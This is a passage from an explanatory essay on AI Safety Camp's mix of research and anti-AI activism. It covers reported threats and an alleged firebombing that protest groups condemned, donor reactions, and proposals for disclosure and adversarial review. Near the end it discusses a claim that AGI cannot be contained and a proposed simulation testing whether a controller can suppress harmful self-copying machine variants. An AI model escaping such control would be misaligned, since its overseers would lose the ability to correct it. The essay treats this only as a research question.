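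Accounts differ on how serious the threat was. Goldman reports that callers told police he had threatened to murder people at several OpenAI offices. Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and a senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of a threat being carried out. The man disappeared and was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026.

That article followed another incident, in which a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and had stopped posting when told that it would. The group also said that it had removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders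 are deeply committed to nonviolence.

Nothing indicates that AI Safety Camp had any part in these events, and neither Goldman nor WIRED mentions it. The member who stood in the way of the founder getting the money was the one the camp had accepted as a project lead, which reflects well on its choice.

Critics disagree about how much responsibility peaceful groups have for violence by others. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalize young and anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against equating people who want to regulate or pause technology with those who want to destroy it. He thought that blaming violence on the mere existence of such groups would be wrong, and that ignoring their concerns could make matters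 worse. Both could be right, because a group that is not to blame for an attack can still choose words that make one less likely. Yakko reportedly disliked the founder's gloomy messaging and wanted Stop AI to sound more hopeful.

Association with activism can harm a research program even if the program did nothing wrong. Applications to join the 11th edition's teams closed on November 23, two days after the lockdown. Someone who wanted to study how language models work and hoped to be hired by an AI company might have hesitated to join a program that had just advertised a Stop AI project. The project is missing from the edition's homepage, but nobody has explained why, so its absence doesn't show that the organizers reacted to the events.

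But radical groups sometimes help moderate ones. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) reports on surveys of 1,415 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted a major motorway for several days. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to support Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, more than they had before. The researchers could not randomly assign people to hear about the protests, so something else may explain the link. If the effect is real and carries over to AI, Stop AI's nonviolent protests may help PauseAI. It's much less clear that they would help someone who studies neural networks, and the study isn't evidence that threats of violence would be harmless.

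PauseAI US, the separate American organization, shows how a protest group can reduce the risk. Its volunteers sign an agreement to obey the law and remain nonviolent. Organizers check every sign for words or images that might suggest violence, and assign someone to keep the sidewalk clear. AI Safety Camp's published criteria for downside risk deal mainly with speeding up AI capabilities and spreading dangerous information. The camp's organizers could also ask anyone proposing a protest project how they would train volunteers, who would give legal advice, and what they would do about a member who rejected nonviolence, which Stop AI had to decide within a few days.

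### Who stays away and who comes

The camp has gained and lost support through its activism. Two donors paid specifically for stop/pause work, while Chen gave less because of it. Linsefors has said that the camp received anonymous donations from people who didn't want their reputations linked to it, although the activism may not have been their reason. Leklem, who was leaving a career in the US government, gave money explicitly to help the camp shape discussion and action on slowing AI down in 2026.

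A former participant warned that people working in governments might find it risky to lead a project in a program that also hosts grassroots campaigns. Leklem is an exception, but joined a team rather than leading one and was already leaving government. An official who intended to stay might have decided differently and would have had no reason to announce it, so the people this mix puts off are generally harder to count than those it attracts.

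Kallay's project on consumer pressure was meant to serve the values of most people, and Kallay used its listing on AI Safety Camp's site to turn away "rationalists, transhumanists, etc." (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human biological limits.) Kallay may have feared that people from the AI safety field would take over the project and steer it toward their own concerns. That is a fair worry, because the field is small and close-knit and its members have unusual views about the future.

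The exclusion is a poor solution, though. Nobody on a team of about five can represent most of humanity, whichever communities they belong to. If the team wanted to know what consumers value, it could ask a few hundred of them. To score AI companies, the team also needs people who can tell whether a company's safety claims make sense, and many of those people read LessWrong. Applicants have to guess who else "etc." excludes. Kallay could have asked applicants to accept the goal of serving ordinary consumers and rejected anyone who wouldn't, without mentioning what they call themselves.

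The listing affected one project out of 27, and a rationalist could apply to any of the others. It was possible because the camp lets its leads choose their teams. But it also shows a risk of combining research with activism, since an activist may see a group as part of the problem when that group supplies many of the program's researchers, donors and alumni. The organizers published the listing under the camp's name, so a reader could easily take it as the camp's opinion.

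### Do researchers and activists correct each other?

The best reason for putting researchers and activists in the same program is that each group can check the other. Activists can ask researchers who benefits from their work and whether a company could misuse it. According to Transformer, people in the AI safety field often share funders, offices, friends and partners with the companies they are supposed to check, which makes groupthink more likely. Activists such as labor organizers and illustrators don't have those ties. Researchers can tell activists when a slogan goes beyond the evidence, for example when "nobody can prove it safe" becomes "it can't be made safe".

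Some of the camp's projects are well suited to a program that combines research and activism. In the 11th edition, Sean Herrington planned to map the assumptions behind predictions of AI catastrophe and find the smallest set sufficient for human extinction. A campaign could use the result to drop claims it doesn't need and concentrate on defending the rest, while a skeptic could use it to see which assumptions to attack.

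But there is little evidence that such correction happens often. Teams share an opening weekend and a final conference but otherwise mostly work alone, so they can easily ignore each other. AI Safety Camp assigns each proposal to the organizer whose ideas match it best, so the person who helps an advocate improve a plan is usually another advocate. The other people who comment on the plan don't have to include a skeptic. Participants who do argue also need some way to find out who is right. Ellen debated the control argument at length with Bushnaq during the 6th edition, and neither persuaded the other.

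The camp's 10th edition also hosted a project to help PauseAI's global organization grow alongside the Stop AI project, although PauseAI US has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. The two teams could have compared their approaches, for example by handing out flyers in similar neighborhoods and counting how many people signed up, but the published summaries include no such comparison.

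### Keeping the two apart, and making them argue

AI Safety Camp began separating research from activism in its 9th edition, when organizers Remmelt and Linsefors agreed to split the program into two streams. Linsefors explained in the discussion of their appeal that they did this because they held different beliefs about AI risk. The camp has since kept separate headings for the two kinds of project. Its latest appeal directed questions about research to Kralisch and questions about stop/pause projects to Ellen.

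This protects the research from interference, since an activist can't veto a technical project. It does less for outsiders, who see research and activism under one name and aren't shown which projects have a conclusion to defend. Ellen's attempt to prove AGI uncontainable was listed with the research on evaluating risks, although Ellen was also the organizer responsible for projects on stopping AI. The subject belonged there, but the heading gave visitors to the site no sign that Ellen already believed AGI was uncontainable.

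Splitting the camp into two organizations would make the difference between research and activism clearer. It would also end what contact the two sides have and double some of the administrative work for a program that can barely pay two people. Disclosure would take less work. Each project listing could include a few lines on what the team hopes to change, which companies or campaigns its lead has worked with, and what finding would count against the project's premise. Teams funded or advised by an AI company would have to disclose the same information as teams connected with PauseAI.

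The organizers could also have each team's main conclusion reviewed by someone who disagrees with it before the final presentation. The reviewer couldn't block anything, but the team would publish the objections with its reply. If each review took three hours, 27 projects would need 81 hours of volunteers' time in total, less than the 140 hours expected of each participant. Finding 27 well-informed people willing to do it would be the hard part. An advocacy team could have its factual claims reviewed this way, though reviewers couldn't check a flyer campaign as they would a proof.

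Linsefors has proposed going further with adversarial collaborations, in which people who disagree investigate a question together. A lead would state a position in the project proposal, which the camp would publish as usual. Anyone who disagreed could then apply to join the team, which might also have a moderator. Linsefors wanted both sides to start with strong reasons for their views, since a half-hearted opponent would probably overlook important arguments. The participants could also go deeper in three months than in a public debate.

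Linsefors thought Landry's argument pointed to a real risk, but did not know whether it proved that an AGI can't stay aligned or only identified one more problem to solve. After talking to several people about it, Linsefors concluded that the main disagreement was over how well machinery can correct its own errors. Landry and Sandberg had reached a similar point in one of their conversations, but ran out of time.

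Such a team could start by agreeing on a simulated population of machines that copy themselves with occasional errors, and on how much the controller can see and do. Each side would write down its prediction before running the simulation. If the controller kept harmful variants rare even as the population grew, Landry's supporters would have to explain what the simulation left out, and if it failed, the skeptics would have to. The result wouldn't settle what a real AGI would do, but it would show more exactly where the two sides disagree. None of the projects announced for the 11th edition was designed this way, although a lead could propose such a project under the existing rules.
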